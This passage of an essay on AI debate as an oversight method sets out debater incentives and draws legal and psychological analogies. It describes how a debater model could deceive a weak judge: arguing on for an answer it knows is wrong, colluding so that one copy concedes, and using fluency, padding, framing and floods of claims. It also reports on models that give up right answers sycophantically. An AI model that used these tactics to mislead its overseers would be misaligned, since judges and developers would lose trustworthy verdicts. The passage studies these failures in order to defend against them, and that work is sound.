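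Judges aren't supposed to supply arguments that a party has left out. Evelyn Sineneng-Smith, an immigration consultant, charged clients for applications under a programme that had closed to them. A jury convicted her of encouraging people to stay in the country illegally. On appeal, the judges asked outside groups to argue a point she hadn't raised, that the statute restricted too much free speech, and then struck the statute down on that ground. The Supreme Court unanimously set this decision aside in *United States v. Sineneng-Smith* (2020). It relied on the party presentation principle, under which the parties frame the dispute and judges decide what the parties present. When another defendant raised the free-speech argument himself, in *United States v. Hansen* (2023), the Court rejected it.

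Courts are more cautious when a party concedes the whole case. Government lawyers confess error when they tell an appeal court that a conviction should be overturned. Under *Young v. United States* (1942), judges give such a confession great weight but must still examine the case themselves, partly because their decision will bind people who had no say in the concession.

*Glossip v. Oklahoma* (2025) shows how far that examination can go. Richard Glossip faced execution for the 1997 murder of his employer, motel owner Barry Van Treese. Justin Sneed, who had beaten Van Treese to death, testified that Glossip hired him. Sneed also testified that he had never seen a psychiatrist. The state later agreed that a jail psychiatrist had prescribed him lithium and that prosecutors had let the false testimony stand. Oklahoma's attorney general, Gentner Drummond, confessed error and supported a new trial.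 According to Constitutional Law Reporter, the Oklahoma Court of Criminal Appeals denied the unopposed petition without a hearing. The court held that state procedural law barred Glossip's claims and that the concession had no basis in law or fact.

In the Supreme Court, the prisoner and the state wanted the same result, so the Court appointed a lawyer, Christopher Michel, to defend the judgment. According to SCOTUSblog, the justices also told both sides and Michel to address whether the Court could review the state decision. Van Treese's family filed a brief disputing the state's reading of the prosecutors' notes. Without Michel and the family, the justices would have heard only from people who thought the conviction should be overturned.

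Drummond replied to the appointed lawyers that when prosecutors recognise they have overstepped, courts can't treat this as "just another litigation position" (quoted in the Equal Justice Initiative's *Supreme Court Orders New Trial for Condemned Oklahoma Man*). The D.C. Office of the Attorney General, which led a coalition of 11 attorneys general, called such confessions of error "extraordinarily rare". Their rarity is a good reason to take them seriously, because prosecutors have little to gain from undoing their office's convictions, but a confession could still be mistaken or reflect a new attorney general's different political interests.

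The Court ordered a new trial by five votes to three, with one of the three agreeing in part (Ballotpedia, *Glossip v. Oklahoma*). The majority examined the testimony and found the violation itself. Oklahoma had conceded only that the trial was unfair, and in June 2026 it still planned to try Glossip for murder again, without seeking the death penalty (Associated Press, *Former Oklahoma death row inmate back in court*, 2026). In November the state dropped the murder charge and Glossip agreed to plead guilty to a lesser one (Segura and Smith, *Oklahoma Drops Murder Charge Against Richard Glossip, Avoiding Third Trial*, 2026), so no new jury will decide whether Sneed told the truth about who hired him.

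### Why a zero-sum game never rewards conceding the case

In an AI debate where a win is worth 1 and a loss or concession is worth −1, a debater may realise that its answer is wrong but think there is a probability p that the judge will accept it anyway. On average, arguing on is then worth p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1), or 2p − 1, which is 2p more than conceding. With a 10% chance of fooling the judge, for example, the debater expects −0.8 from arguing on and −1 from conceding. The two are equal only when p is zero, which is roughly when Irving and colleagues expected a debater to resign.

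Conceding a point can make a debater look fair to the judge and raise its chance of winning from, say, 50% to 55%. But this rewards the debater for looking fair, and an empty phrase like "to be sure" might work just as well.

Peer review isn't zero-sum, and authors routinely concede points. An author who grants an objection and fixes the paper often gets it published, and the referee loses nothing. The prospect of publication can make conceding too attractive. In 2003, Arthur Bedeian published a survey of authors in two leading management journals, in which about a quarter said they had made changes they believed were wrong.

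If a debater in AI debate gets 1 for winning and −1 for losing, developers could reduce the penalty for conceding by giving a debater that concedes a reward c, greater than −1. A debater that maximizes its expected reward would then concede whenever it thinks its chance of winning, p, is below (1 + c) ÷ 2. If c is −0.5, that threshold is 25%.

Debaters are bad at estimating that chance, though. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) asked models to bet on their own success as a debate went on. The average bet rose from about 73% at the start to 83% by the end, although the two sides' true chances must average 50%. Even when the researchers told each model that it faced an identical copy and had exactly a 50% chance, the average bet rose from 50% to 57%. A debater that puts its chances at 73% would concede only for a reward above 0.46, nearly half the reward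 for winning.

A smaller penalty for conceding also encourages collusion. If one side receives −0.5 for conceding and the other still receives 1 for winning, their combined score is 0.5, whereas the scores in a contested debate always add up to zero. Two copies of one model would therefore get their highest combined score if one of them conceded immediately.

### Letting debaters change sides

Jiang and colleagues' experiments included a question about which intermediate result is needed to make 24 from the numbers 3, 3, 7 and 7, using each once. Claude Sonnet 4 chose 3/7, because (3 + 3/7) × 7 = 24. GPT-4o chose 6. Under the debate's rules, GPT-4o had to defend 6 for five rounds and could not concede the case. It never found an equation that used 6 and all four numbers, and it granted that Claude's solution was valid, though it complained that fractions made the solution complicated.

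Jiang and colleagues propose a cooperative alternative, Disagreement Resolution. Two models answer a question independently and give their reasons. On each turn, each model reads the other's argument, lists the points on which they conflict and decides which of them has the stronger argument on each. This is meant to isolate the crux of the disagreement. The model then keeps its answer or adopts the other's, and reports low, medium or high confidence. The discussion stops when they agree, or after five turns. A weaker model acts as judge and can accept or overrule an agreed answer.

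Jiang and colleagues name four kinds of move. A model with the right answer shows *persistence* if it keeps it and *overthinking* if it switches to the wrong one. A model with the wrong answer shows *recovery* if it switches to the right one and *stubbornness* if it doesn't. An "agreement trap" occurs when both models settle on the wrong answer.

The researchers used 620 difficult multiple-choice questions on which one model was right and the other wrong. The table gives the percentage of correct final answers, averaged over three sets of questions and two judges, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B.

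| Method | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.2 | 19.9 | 19.6 |
| Debate | 52.2 | 46.3 | 49.2 |
| Both models advise the judge separately | 59.3 | 54.6 | 57.0 |
| Disagreement Resolution | 56.5 | 67.6 | 62.1 |
| Stronger model's first answer | 64.4 | 64.9 | 64.6 |

Disagreement Resolution beat debate in 10 of 12 comparisons, and 8 of the differences were statistically significant. It beat debate in 11 of 12 when the researchers rebalanced the questions so that each model was initially right about half the time. But debate was a weak baseline here, since choosing between the two answers at random would have scored 50%. Always taking the stronger model's first answer would have done slightly better than Disagreement Resolution. For GPT-4o and Claude, showing the judge their separate advice also did slightly better than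 Disagreement Resolution. The advantage over debate also depended on the judge being weak. When GPT-4o and Claude were the advisers, more capable judges did better with debate.

The judge hardly mattered in Disagreement Resolution. The models reached agreement at least 96% of the time, and GPT-4o-mini accepted 605 of 607 agreed answers. More than a third of the disputes ended with the wrong answer, so in most of these the models must have agreed on a wrong answer that the judge then accepted.

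Jiang and colleagues also report how often each model made each kind of move. Readers can use these figures to calculate how often a model conceded when it was right and when it was wrong.

| Model | Gave way when right | Gave way when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 49% |
| GLM-4.6 | 59% | 69% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 27% | 48% |

GPT-4o conceded just as often when it was right as when it was wrong, so its concessions were almost no evidence of which answer was correct. Kimi's concessions were somewhat informative, which probably helps explain why its pair did better. Confidence reports did little to identify bad moves, because models that ended a turn on the wrong answer usually still reported high confidence.

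This also weakens the theory behind the method. Jiang and colleagues prove that cooperation beats debate for a sufficiently weak judge if the models' confidence is accurate enough. Their proof guarantees that both models end on the right answer with probability at least 1 − 8β, where β is the average squared gap between a model's confidence and the outcome. That bound falls to zero when β reaches 0.125. Averaged over all the moves in the experiment, β was about 0.24 to 0.27 for each of the four models.

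The researchers assume throughout that the models follow their instructions and reason honestly. Disagreement Resolution looks more vulnerable to a dishonest model than debate does, though the researchers say the two are similarly vulnerable. In Disagreement Resolution, a dishonest model can keep its answer until an honest but agreeable partner concedes. The judge then sees two models in agreement and almost always accepts their answer. In a debate, the honest side has to keep objecting, so the judge at least hears that something may be wrong.

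### Models that give way when they are right

Other experiments suggest that agreeable partners are common. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, formed groups of three from three models and gave each group two rounds of discussion, followed by a majority vote. On common-sense questions, all ten groups became less accurate, some only slightly. Across the experiments, models switched from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right, and were most likely to abandon a right answer when nobody else in the group shared it. The researchers then told the models to maximise their score, with a point for each correct answer. This didn't reduce the switches from right to wrong, and in many cases there were more of them.

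Researchers call excessive agreement of this kind sycophancy, a word they first used for models that flatter their users. Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, studied discussions where at least one model began with the right answer and another disagreed. On common-sense questions, two copies of Llama 3.3 70B failed to agree on the right answer in 86% of these discussions. That figure includes discussions that ended in disagreement, so it overstates how often the right side gave way. With three copies, the figure was 49%. Groups did best when some models were told to seek agreement and others were told to resist it.

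In Bertalanič and Fortuna's *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), copies of small models discussing in groups of ten adopted the most common answer up to 85.5% of the time. Copies that reconsidered their answers alone were at least as accurate, and discussion used 2.1 to 3.4 times as much text.

Models should sometimes give way. In the discussions that Li and colleagues ran, changes for the better outnumbered changes for the worse by about three to one. In follow-up tests with reasoning models, some larger than Bertalanič and Fortuna's, copies that talked to each other ended with more correct answers than copies that reconsidered alone, though some differences were small. More reasoning made both good and bad changes rarer without eliminating either.

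Prasad and Nguyen put their models in a contest, and the models expected to win every debate. Wynn and colleagues told theirs to use the other answers as advice and give an updated answer, which practically invites a change, and those models gave way even when they were right. A model's willingness to concede therefore depends a good deal on the role it has been given, so a judge who sees a concession needs some other way to tell whether it was justified.

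### Making concession cheap but checked

The Supreme Court's solution in *Glossip* could work for AI debate. When a debater concedes, developers could have a fresh copy of the model, which hasn't seen the concession, defend the abandoned answer for one more round. If an honest model had conceded too easily, its answer would then get a second defender. This adds little work if concessions are rare, but in Disagreement Resolution they ended nearly every dispute. Another risk is that a weak judge may accept a wrong answer after hearing a good defence of it, as the debate results above suggest.

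To reduce that risk, the rules could require the conceding model to name the step that led it to concede, and let the new defender dispute only that step. In the puzzle about 24, GPT-4o would point to Claude's equation, and the judge could do the arithmetic. In the dispute over the letter, Vera likewise gave up her claim because of one date that anyone could look up. If a model can't name such a step, its concession deserves more suspicion.

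Letting a critic agree with a proposer, as Elasky and colleagues did, also means the critic loses little by conceding, but somebody still has to find out when the critic agreed wrongly. One way is to audit a random sample of concessions. Suppose conceding scores 0, and developers check 10% of concessions against the true answer and deduct 5 points when a debater conceded despite being right. A debater that gives up a right answer then loses 0.5 points on average.

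| Debater's situation | Arguing on | Conceding, no audits | Conceding, with audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its answer is right, with a 40% chance of winning | −0.2 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Its answer is wrong, with a 40% chance of winning | −0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Its answer is wrong, with a 70% chance of winning | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |

Without audits, both debaters that expect to lose would concede, but with audits only the one with the wrong answer does. The fine also discourages two copies from agreeing that one will always concede, at least when that one has the right answer. But audits of concessions don't affect the debater in the last row, which has a wrong answer and a judge it can probably fool. To make it concede, developers would have to set the reward for conceding above 0.4 or audit its victories as well.

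These calculations assume the debater knows whether it is right and how likely it is to win, but evidence on overconfidence suggests it often won't. Jiang and colleagues only prompted their models, so their results don't show how models would concede after training on such rewards. Audits also need questions with known answers. Developers could train debaters on those questions and hope the habit of conceding carries over to harder ones, where developers would have to rely on an appointed defender.

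## How fluent and long writing sways judges

A debater with the wrong answer will keep arguing if it expects to fool the judge, and sometimes it can do that just by writing smoothly or at length. Psychologists use the term "processing fluency" for how easily a person takes in a text. According to *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, the usual explanation for why fluency matters is that people learn from experience that true statements tend to be easier to process, so they come to treat ease as a sign of truth. Length probably works in a similar way. A long report usually takes more work than a short one, so readers take length as a sign of care. Both habits are usually sensible, but they can mislead a judge when a debater exploits them.

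### Rhyme, repetition and print

In *The Keats heuristic*, McGlone and Tofighbakhsh (1999) asked 60 students to rate, from 1 to 9, how accurately 30 unfamiliar sayings described human behaviour. Each saying had a rhyming version, such as "Woes unite foes", and two versions that replaced one of the rhyming words, such as "Woes unite enemies". Each student saw only one version of each saying. The rhyming versions averaged 6.38, and the other two averaged 5.15 and 5.33. The researchers then asked whether rhyming sayings are more accurate than others, and all 60 students said no.

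The students also rated how easy each saying was to understand, and rhyme made no difference to these ratings. They may have believed the rhymes simply because they liked them. In a second paper, *Birds of a feather flock conjointly (?)* (2000), the same researchers suggested instead that rhyme makes a sentence easier to process, and that readers mistake this ease for conviction.

People rate a statement as slightly truer when they have met it before. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants and found a difference of 0.37 of a standard deviation. With a difference of that size, a repeated statement would get a higher rating than a new one about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if repetition had no effect. A debater can repeat a claim in every round, as the critic in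 Elasky and colleagues' grid debate did with its illegal 7.

The evidence that easily readable print makes statements more believable is weaker. *Processing of veracity cues* describes a well-known experiment by Reber and Schwarz in which readers judged statements in black on white to be true more often than chance, but not statements in yellow on white. In *Revisiting the Effect of Discrepant Perceptual Fluency on Truth Judgments*, Aktepe and Heck (2024) tried to replicate a later experiment of this kind. People read the high-contrast statements faster but didn't rate them as any truer. So a debater who makes a text easier to read won't always make it more believable.

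### The Dr Fox lectures

In 1973, Donald Naftulin, John Ware and Frank Donnelly hired an actor, introduced him as Dr Fox, and had him lecture on game theory and the education of physicians. He was warm and funny, but his script was full of double talk, invented words and contradictions. His audiences of psychiatrists, psychologists, social-work educators and administrators rated him extremely favourably (Education Week, 2014). The researchers concluded that satisfied students may only think they have learned, although they hadn't tested what anyone learned.

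Ware and Williams (1974), in *An Experimental Study of the "Doctor Fox Effect"*, added a test of what students learned. They filmed the same actor giving three versions of a lecture on the biochemistry of memory, with 26, 14 and 4 substantive points. He delivered each version once in a lively manner and once in a flat one. Each of 207 students watched one of the six recordings, rated it and answered 26 questions on the subject.

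| Points in the lecture | Average rating, lively | Average rating, flat | Average test score, lively | Average test score, flat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 | 58.0 | 48.7 | 12.5 | 9.5 |
| 14 | 59.1 | 35.5 | 10.9 | 7.7 |
| 4 | 53.9 | 34.4 | 9.5 | 8.4 |

Students rated the three lively lectures about equally, whatever they contained. When the delivery was flat, they rated the lecture that covered 26 points well above the one that covered 14. But lively delivery also raised test scores, so the students had some reason to like it. They may have paid more attention, or tried harder on the test.

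Two later studies found limits to this effect. For *The Doctor Fox research (1973) rerevisited* (2014), Eyal Peer and Elisha Babad showed the original video to new groups of students. These students also rated Dr Fox highly and said they had enjoyed the lecture, but when asked directly, they didn't claim to have learned anything. In *Effects of expressiveness, content coverage, and incentive on multidimensional student rating scales* (1981), Marsh and Ware reanalysed two earlier experiments. When students had an incentive to learn the material, lively delivery raised only their rating of the lecturer's enthusiasm, and the content determined their rating of his knowledge. Without an incentive, delivery affected every rating more than content did.

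A debate judge should therefore do better when asked which answer is right than when asked which side argued well, and better still when getting it right has consequences. A person paid a flat fee to read hundreds of debates is more like the students who had no reason to learn.

### Padded reviews

The best field evidence comes from peer review. For *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (2023), Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues took ten reviews of papers submitted to NeurIPS 2022, a large machine-learning conference, and lengthened each one without adding information. They repeated the summary in other sections, turned the review form's headings into introductory sentences, and copied in the paper's abstract. The average length rose from 268 words to 755. They then gave each of 458 experienced reviewers a paper and one review of it, either original or padded, and asked them to score the review from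 1 to 7.

The original reviews averaged 3.73 and the padded versions 4.29. For a given review, a randomly chosen score for the padded version would be higher than one for the original 64% of the time, counting ties as half. The evaluators included 124 people who had overseen other reviewers at the conference, and they also scored the padded versions higher, by 0.39 points. All the evaluators were volunteers with nothing at stake, and none had reviewed the paper in question, so people who knew the paper better or had more to lose might have noticed the filler.

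The trial is unusually relevant to debate because the people in it were judging criticism. A critic in an AI debate could restate the proposer's solution at length before objecting to it, much as the padded reviews restated the paper.

Length can still be a sign of quality. Goldberg and colleagues cite a study in which the length of an accepted article's reviews correlated with the number of citations it later received. Evaluators evidently respond to substance as well as length. In another study Goldberg and colleagues cite, researchers sent reviewers a fictitious medical manuscript with known flaws, and editors tended to give higher ratings to the reviews that reported more of them.

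### Readable briefs, long briefs and philosophy papers

Judges often complain about badly written briefs, but showing that bad writing loses cases is hard. Long and Christensen (2011), in *Does the Readability of Your Brief Affect Your Chance of Winning an Appeal?*, scored 882 briefs from state courts, federal courts and the US Supreme Court with two standard readability formulas and found no significant relationship with winning. These formulas use only words per sentence and syllables per word. A brief would get the same score with its sentences shuffled, so the result is weak evidence about whether clear reasoning helps.

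Shaun Spencer and Adam Feldman got a very different result by comparing the two sides' briefs in the same dispute. They studied motions for summary judgment, in which one party asks a trial judge to decide the case without a trial. According to *Research on Persuasive Legal Writing*, that party had a 42% chance of winning when its brief was significantly less readable than its opponent's, and an 85% chance when it was significantly more readable. Readability may not have caused the whole difference, because good lawyers probably write more readable briefs and also choose better arguments, and a strong case is easier to explain. Spencer and Feldman controlled for several such factors, but they couldn't randomly assign how readable each brief was.

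Evidence from the Supreme Court points the other way. Pamela Corley and Feldman examined briefs to the Court in *Does Quality Matter?* (2023), and The Volokh Conspiracy's *Does the Quality of Brief Writing Affect the Outcome of Supreme Court Decisions?* reports that the quality of the writing may matter less than some people thought. Part of the difficulty, Feldman notes in *Counting on Quality*, is that lawyers and judges disagree about what makes a brief good.

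Judges also complain that briefs are too long. *Inputs and Outputs on Appeal* (Samaha, Heise and Sisk, 2020) examined three federal appeals courts and found no evidence that shorter briefs are more persuasive. The researchers think extra length, if it matters at all, probably helps appellants, mostly when the brief is already long. They tried to control for the lawyers' resources and the complexity of the case, because a complex case may give an appellant both more to write about and more errors to complain of.

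There is hardly any evidence from philosophy. Nobody seems to have padded a philosophy paper, sent both versions to referees and compared the reports. Cooper and colleagues' ratings come closest, but the team didn't vary the length of any critique, and their own long critiques were nearly always strong, so length in that dataset is a fairly reliable sign of strength. Philosophers' writing may even sway readers by being difficult rather than fluent. Dan Sperber argued in "The Guru Effect" (2010) that readers who can't follow an admired thinker may mistake obscurity for depth. If Sperber is right, a difficult text can gain credit from readers who already trust its author, but an anonymous AI debater can't count on that trust.

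### Models as judges

Language models that judge other models' answers have shown the same bias towards length. In 2023, Lianmin Zheng and colleagues took answers that contained a numbered list, had a model reword the list without adding information, and put the reworded list before the original. GPT-3.5 and an early Claude model preferred the padded answer about nine times in ten, and GPT-4 about one time in ten. In 2024, Yann Dubois and colleagues told a version of GPT-4 to answer either concisely or in as much detail as possible, and had a model judge compare those answers with the same version's ordinary ones. The concise answers won 23% of the time and the detailed ones 64%. Some of that gap is fair, since a detailed answer can be more useful, but a judge who scored only correctness would have had much less reason to prefer it.

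Those judges are several generations old, and the improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 suggests that crude padding may not sway current models. A 2026 result suggests that one-sided argument still does. When Elasky and colleagues let a proposer defend its solution with no critic present, the judges became more willing to accept the solution whether it was right or wrong. The defence added arguments as well as length, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of length. But judges responding only to good arguments should have become more willing to accept right solutions and less willing to accept wrong ones.

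### Models as persuaders

The largest experiments on AI persuasion suggest that people respond to the number of facts a model offers. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults each talk to one of 19 language models about a political issue. Participants rated their agreement with a statement on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared their final ratings with those of people whom no model had tried to persuade.

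The researchers gave the models one of eight persuasion strategies at random. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion by 8.34 points on average. Models told to focus on facts and evidence moved it by 10.60 points, the most of any strategy. Two methods that campaigners favour, appealing to the listener's moral values and drawing out the listener's own experience, did worse than the basic instruction. Tailoring the argument to personal information about the listener added less than half a point.

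Across the eight strategies, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with a further 0.30 points of persuasion. That figure is less certain than one would expect from a study this large, because the researchers randomised the instructions rather than the number of claims, and the instructions may have changed other things too.

The more persuasive models were also less accurate. A model with web access, whose ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers, rated 81% of all the claims as accurate. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to concentrate on facts, it made more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions. But the share that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. In another experiment, a second model chose the most persuasive of at least 12 replies at each turn. With open-source models,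 this increased persuasion by 2.32 points and cut the share of accurate claims by 2.22 points. Developers who train debaters on a judge's verdicts would select for persuasion much more strongly than this.

When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive, so falsehood itself didn't seem to persuade people. More likely, a model asked for a great many facts runs out of accurate ones and adds inaccurate ones.

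The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, instructions and training made 22.1 claims per conversation, 29.7% of them inaccurate. The average across all conditions was 5.6 claims, 16.0% of them inaccurate. That is between six and seven inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with an average of about one. The participants heard only one side, on questions of opinion without a correct answer, so these figures are better evidence about consultancy than about debate. In a debate, an opponent with enough space could object to the inaccurate claims.

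### Whether two fluent debaters cancel out

If style helps both sides equally, it shouldn't change who wins. Suppose a judge gives the honest side 6 points for its argument and the dishonest side 5, then adds 2 points for fluent writing. The dishonest side wins 7 to 6 if only it writes fluently, but loses 8 to 7 if both sides do. Two copies of one model should write about equally well. Spencer and Feldman's result fits this reasoning, since it concerned the gap between two briefs.

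In Elasky and colleagues' three successful pairings, judges approved fewer wrong solutions when a critic answered the proposer. The critic may have helped by balancing the proposer's style, but it also supplied reasons, which could explain some of the improvement. Clarity didn't decide the 2025 debates on moral dilemmas by Carro and colleagues. Debaters won more often when they defended their own views, even though another model rated their arguments for the opposite view as clearer.

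The sum above assumes that fluency adds the same amount to every argument, but the 1974 lectures suggest that it may instead hide the differences between arguments. Students who watched a flat lecture rated the speaker 13 points lower when he covered 14 items instead of 26, while those who watched a lively one rated him slightly higher when he covered fewer. If the same thing happens in debates, a judge could find it harder to tell a good argument from a bad one when both speeches are polished than when both are plain. Neither debater would have an advantage, but the verdict would depend more on chance. However, a debate judge can compare both speeches, whereas each student saw only one lecture.

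Even a model that writes equally well for either side can produce a smoother speech for one of them, because some answers are harder to explain. In the iceberg puzzle, the dishonest debater could say in a sentence that the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, while the honest one had to explain that "the iceberg" had two meanings.

A large number of claims is a bigger problem, because a claim usually takes fewer words to make than to refute. Suppose each debater has 300 words. The dishonest debater makes 20 claims of 15 words each, and 6 of them are false, roughly the proportion of false claims in Hackenburg and colleagues' most persuasive conversations. If each refutation takes 45 words, the honest debater needs 270 words to refute all six and has 30 left for its own case. It could make 20 claims instead, but it would have to find 20 true ones.

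Researchers could measure this by repeating the padded-review trial on debates. They would take finished debates on questions with known answers and pad the winning side, the losing side, both or neither. The effects of padding cancel out if padding one side changes verdicts and padding both changes them back, but not if judges are less accurate when both sides are padded than when neither is. The same test would work with extra claims instead of padding.

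### Remedies

The simplest remedy is a warning. *Birds of a feather flock conjointly (?)* found that rhyme swayed readers less when they were cautioned to separate a saying's poetic qualities from its meaning. The warning didn't remove the effect, however, and it named the exact feature that might mislead readers, which a judge in a debate would often have to work out alone.

Giving separate scores for style and substance is a more formal version of the same idea. Marsh and Ware's motivated students kept the two apart, but the reviewers at NeurIPS did not. On five-point scales, padding raised their scores for how well a review covered the paper (by 0.83), how constructive it was (0.37), how well it supported its points (0.31) and how well the reviewer understood the paper (0.25). Judges who like a text overall may mark it up on everything. A score for useless text, like Cooper and colleagues'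 "dead weight", might work better, because the judge has to look for padding and can count it against the writer.

A word limit stops one side from simply writing more, so it doesn't rely on the judge's self-control. *The AI Conference Peer Review Crisis Demands Author Feedback and Reviewer Rewards* (2025) proposes limits for conference reviews because of Goldberg and colleagues' result. But a side can still gain an advantage by making many short claims, and the limit hurts whoever has the more complicated point to explain. Capping the number of claims too would deal with the first problem. The OpenAI team's rules limited both, allowing two to four claims in 250 characters, but the honest side still ran out of room, so a limit that tight probably does more harm than good.

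Developers could also leave the texts alone and correct the verdicts for length. Dubois and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate how much the difference in length affected a judge's preference, and then predicted what the judge would have preferred if the lengths had been equal. The correction raised the concise answers' win rate from 23% to 42% and lowered the detailed answers' from 64% to 52%. This works for ranking models over many comparisons, but in a single debate it would penalise an honest debater whose explanation needed to be long.

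Structured claims remove more of the style. In the recursive protocols, the judge rules on a single subclaim, which leaves little room for eloquence. A looser version would have a separate model rewrite both speeches in the same plain form before the judge reads them. That should remove rhyme, repetition and filler, but it might also remove a qualification that the dispute depends on. Each debater should therefore be able to check the rewrite of its speech and object to changes.

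Quotations that a program has checked against the source helped judges in the reading experiments, and they work however well or badly the debaters write. But the program needs a text to check against, and it confirms only that the words appear there, not that they support the debater's point. Hackenburg and colleagues' automatic fact-checker shows that developers could extend the method to claims about the world. But if it had deleted every inaccurate claim from the most persuasive conversations, between 15 and 16 accurate ones would have remained, over three times as many as in an average conversation. If people were responding to the number of claims, most of the persuasive effect would have survived. The model would also still have chosen which accurate claims to make.

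## How framing and order sway judges without any false statement

A debater who makes only accurate claims still chooses which ones to make, how to word them and which to put first. These choices frame the case and can change the verdict.

Suppose a landlord wants to evict a tenant, and each side sends the judge one sentence. The landlord writes that the tenant paid the rent late four times in three years. The tenant writes that the rent arrived on time in 32 months out of 36, and that the four late payments came in a winter when the heating was broken. The broken heating is new information, and the judge may be right to think better of the tenant because of it. But "late four times in three years" and "on time in 32 months out of 36" give the same information, so the choice between them shouldn't affect the verdict. Many experiments on framing use equivalent descriptions like these because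 a difference in verdicts then looks like a mistake.

### Philosophers and the order of cases

The order in which people read moral cases can change their judgments, even if they are professional philosophers, who judge imaginary cases as part of their work. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, gave philosophers and two comparison groups pairs of moral cases in different orders. One pair came from the trolley problem. In Switch, as in Thomson's case, someone turns the trolley away from five people and onto one. In Push, someone stops it by pushing a man into its path. Of the philosophers who read a Push case first, 73% gave the two acts the same moral rating, compared with 54% of those who read a Switch case first. People tend to condemn pushing in either order, but they judge Switch more harshly after condemning Push.

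The researchers then asked about the doctrine of double effect, which holds that killing someone as a means to a good end is worse than killing someone as a side effect, and so would justify treating the two cases differently. All the philosophers had read the same cases by then, but 62% of those who had read Switch first supported the doctrine, compared with 46% of those who had read Push first. The shift was larger when the order of a second pair of cases, about moral luck, favoured the same answer. (Moral luck cases ask, for instance, whether a drunk driver who kills someone is more to blame than one who gets home safely.) Schwitzgebel (2012), in *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement*, reports that support for the doctrine was 70% when both orders favoured treating the cases differently and 28% when both favoured treating them alike. Among people with a PhD and a specialism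 or competence in ethics, the figures were 62% and 29%.

That result didn't replicate. If it were solid, a debater could change which general principle a judge accepts just by rearranging the examples. But in *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that 59% of philosophers endorsed the doctrine after reading Switch first and 62% after reading it second, a difference that could easily be chance. The first result could still be right, because the new study left out the moral luck cases, told half the participants to reflect, and had only 66 philosophers take part under conditions close to the original ones.

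The effect on the cases themselves did replicate. The second study had 497 participants with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 academics from other fields. Those in the reflection group were told to consider arguments on both sides, variants of the case and other ways of describing it, and had to wait 15 seconds before answering. They spent about twice as long on each case as the others, but the order swayed them just as much. Among professors specialising in ethics, 26% rated the two trolley cases the same when Switch came first and 56% when it came second.

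Some of this change might be reasonable. Zachary Horne and Jonathan Livengood point out that reading one case can teach you something that bears on the next. That is less plausible for specialists reading a case they have probably taught. Regina Rini suggested that the philosophers who shifted might be those who had never settled on a view. Their shifting would do little harm if they knew they were undecided. But 40% of the philosophers in the second study said they already had a stable opinion about the trolley problem and the doctrine, and the order affected them no less than the others.

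### "Saved" and "die"

The same study also varied the wording of a choice between two programmes. In one version, a disease is expected to kill 800 people. Programme A saves 200 of them for certain, while programme B has a one-in-four chance of saving all 800 and otherwise saves nobody. Other participants read the same problem described in terms of deaths, with 600 people dying under programme A. In the first problem they saw, 32% of philosophers chose programme B when the wording was about saving people, and 79% chose it when the wording was about people dying. The figures for other academics were 43% and 83%. Neither philosophers who said they knew about framing effects nor those who claimed expertise in them did better than the rest.

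The psychologist David Mandel has defended such answers. Readers may take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, and "600 people will die" to mean at least 600, in which case the two descriptions of programme A aren't equivalent. Schwitzgebel and Cushman doubt that this explains their result. Each participant then answered a similar problem with the opposite wording. If people were reading the words in Mandel's way, the second answers should have shown the same gap as the first, but preferences moved closer to an even split.

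Some framings sway philosophers more than others. Horvath and Wiegmann, in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, tested five known biases on moral philosophers and lay people. In one case, a man can make a noise that will draw a shark away from five swimmers and towards a fisherman. Some participants read that this would save the five, and others that it would kill the fisherman. The wording had a significant effect on lay people but not on philosophers. The only framing that clearly swayed philosophers was describing a choice between a certain outcome and a gamble in terms of gains or losses. Across all five cases, though, the framing effects didn't differ significantly between the two groups, and the lay result for the shark case would not be significant after correcting for multiple tests.

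These experiments matter for AI debate because a philosophical argument often ends in an intuition about a case. If the judge's intuition depends on what came before it, a debater can improve its chances by choosing which example the judge meets first. (This is separate from the advantage of speaking last.)

### Sitting judges and stray numbers

Like people given the "saved" and "die" problem, judges can decide differently depending on whether they consider a gain or a loss. In *Inside the Judicial Mind*, Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2001) gave 167 US federal magistrate judges a set of hypothetical cases, including a copyright suit for $200,000 in which each side had an even chance of winning and would spend $50,000 on a trial. Some judges considered whether the plaintiff should accept $60,000 to settle, and the rest whether the defendant should pay $140,000. Either settlement was $10,000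 better for that party than the average result of a trial. About 40% of the judges considering the plaintiff's gain recommended settling, compared with only 25% of those considering the defendant's loss.

The same researchers studied anchoring, in which a number someone has just seen pulls their own estimate towards it. *Can Judges Make Reliable Numeric Judgments?* (Rachlinski, Wistrich and Guthrie, 2015) describes the 2001 anchoring result and later ones. In each experiment below, all the judges read about the same injury or wrong, and some also saw an extra number.

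| Judges | Extra number | Award without it | Award with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal magistrate judges | A groundless motion to dismiss the case as worth less than $75,000 | $1,249,000 (average) | $882,000 (average) |
| Administrative law judges | The plaintiff's remark that someone on a court TV show won $415,300 | $6,250 (median) | $50,000 (median) |
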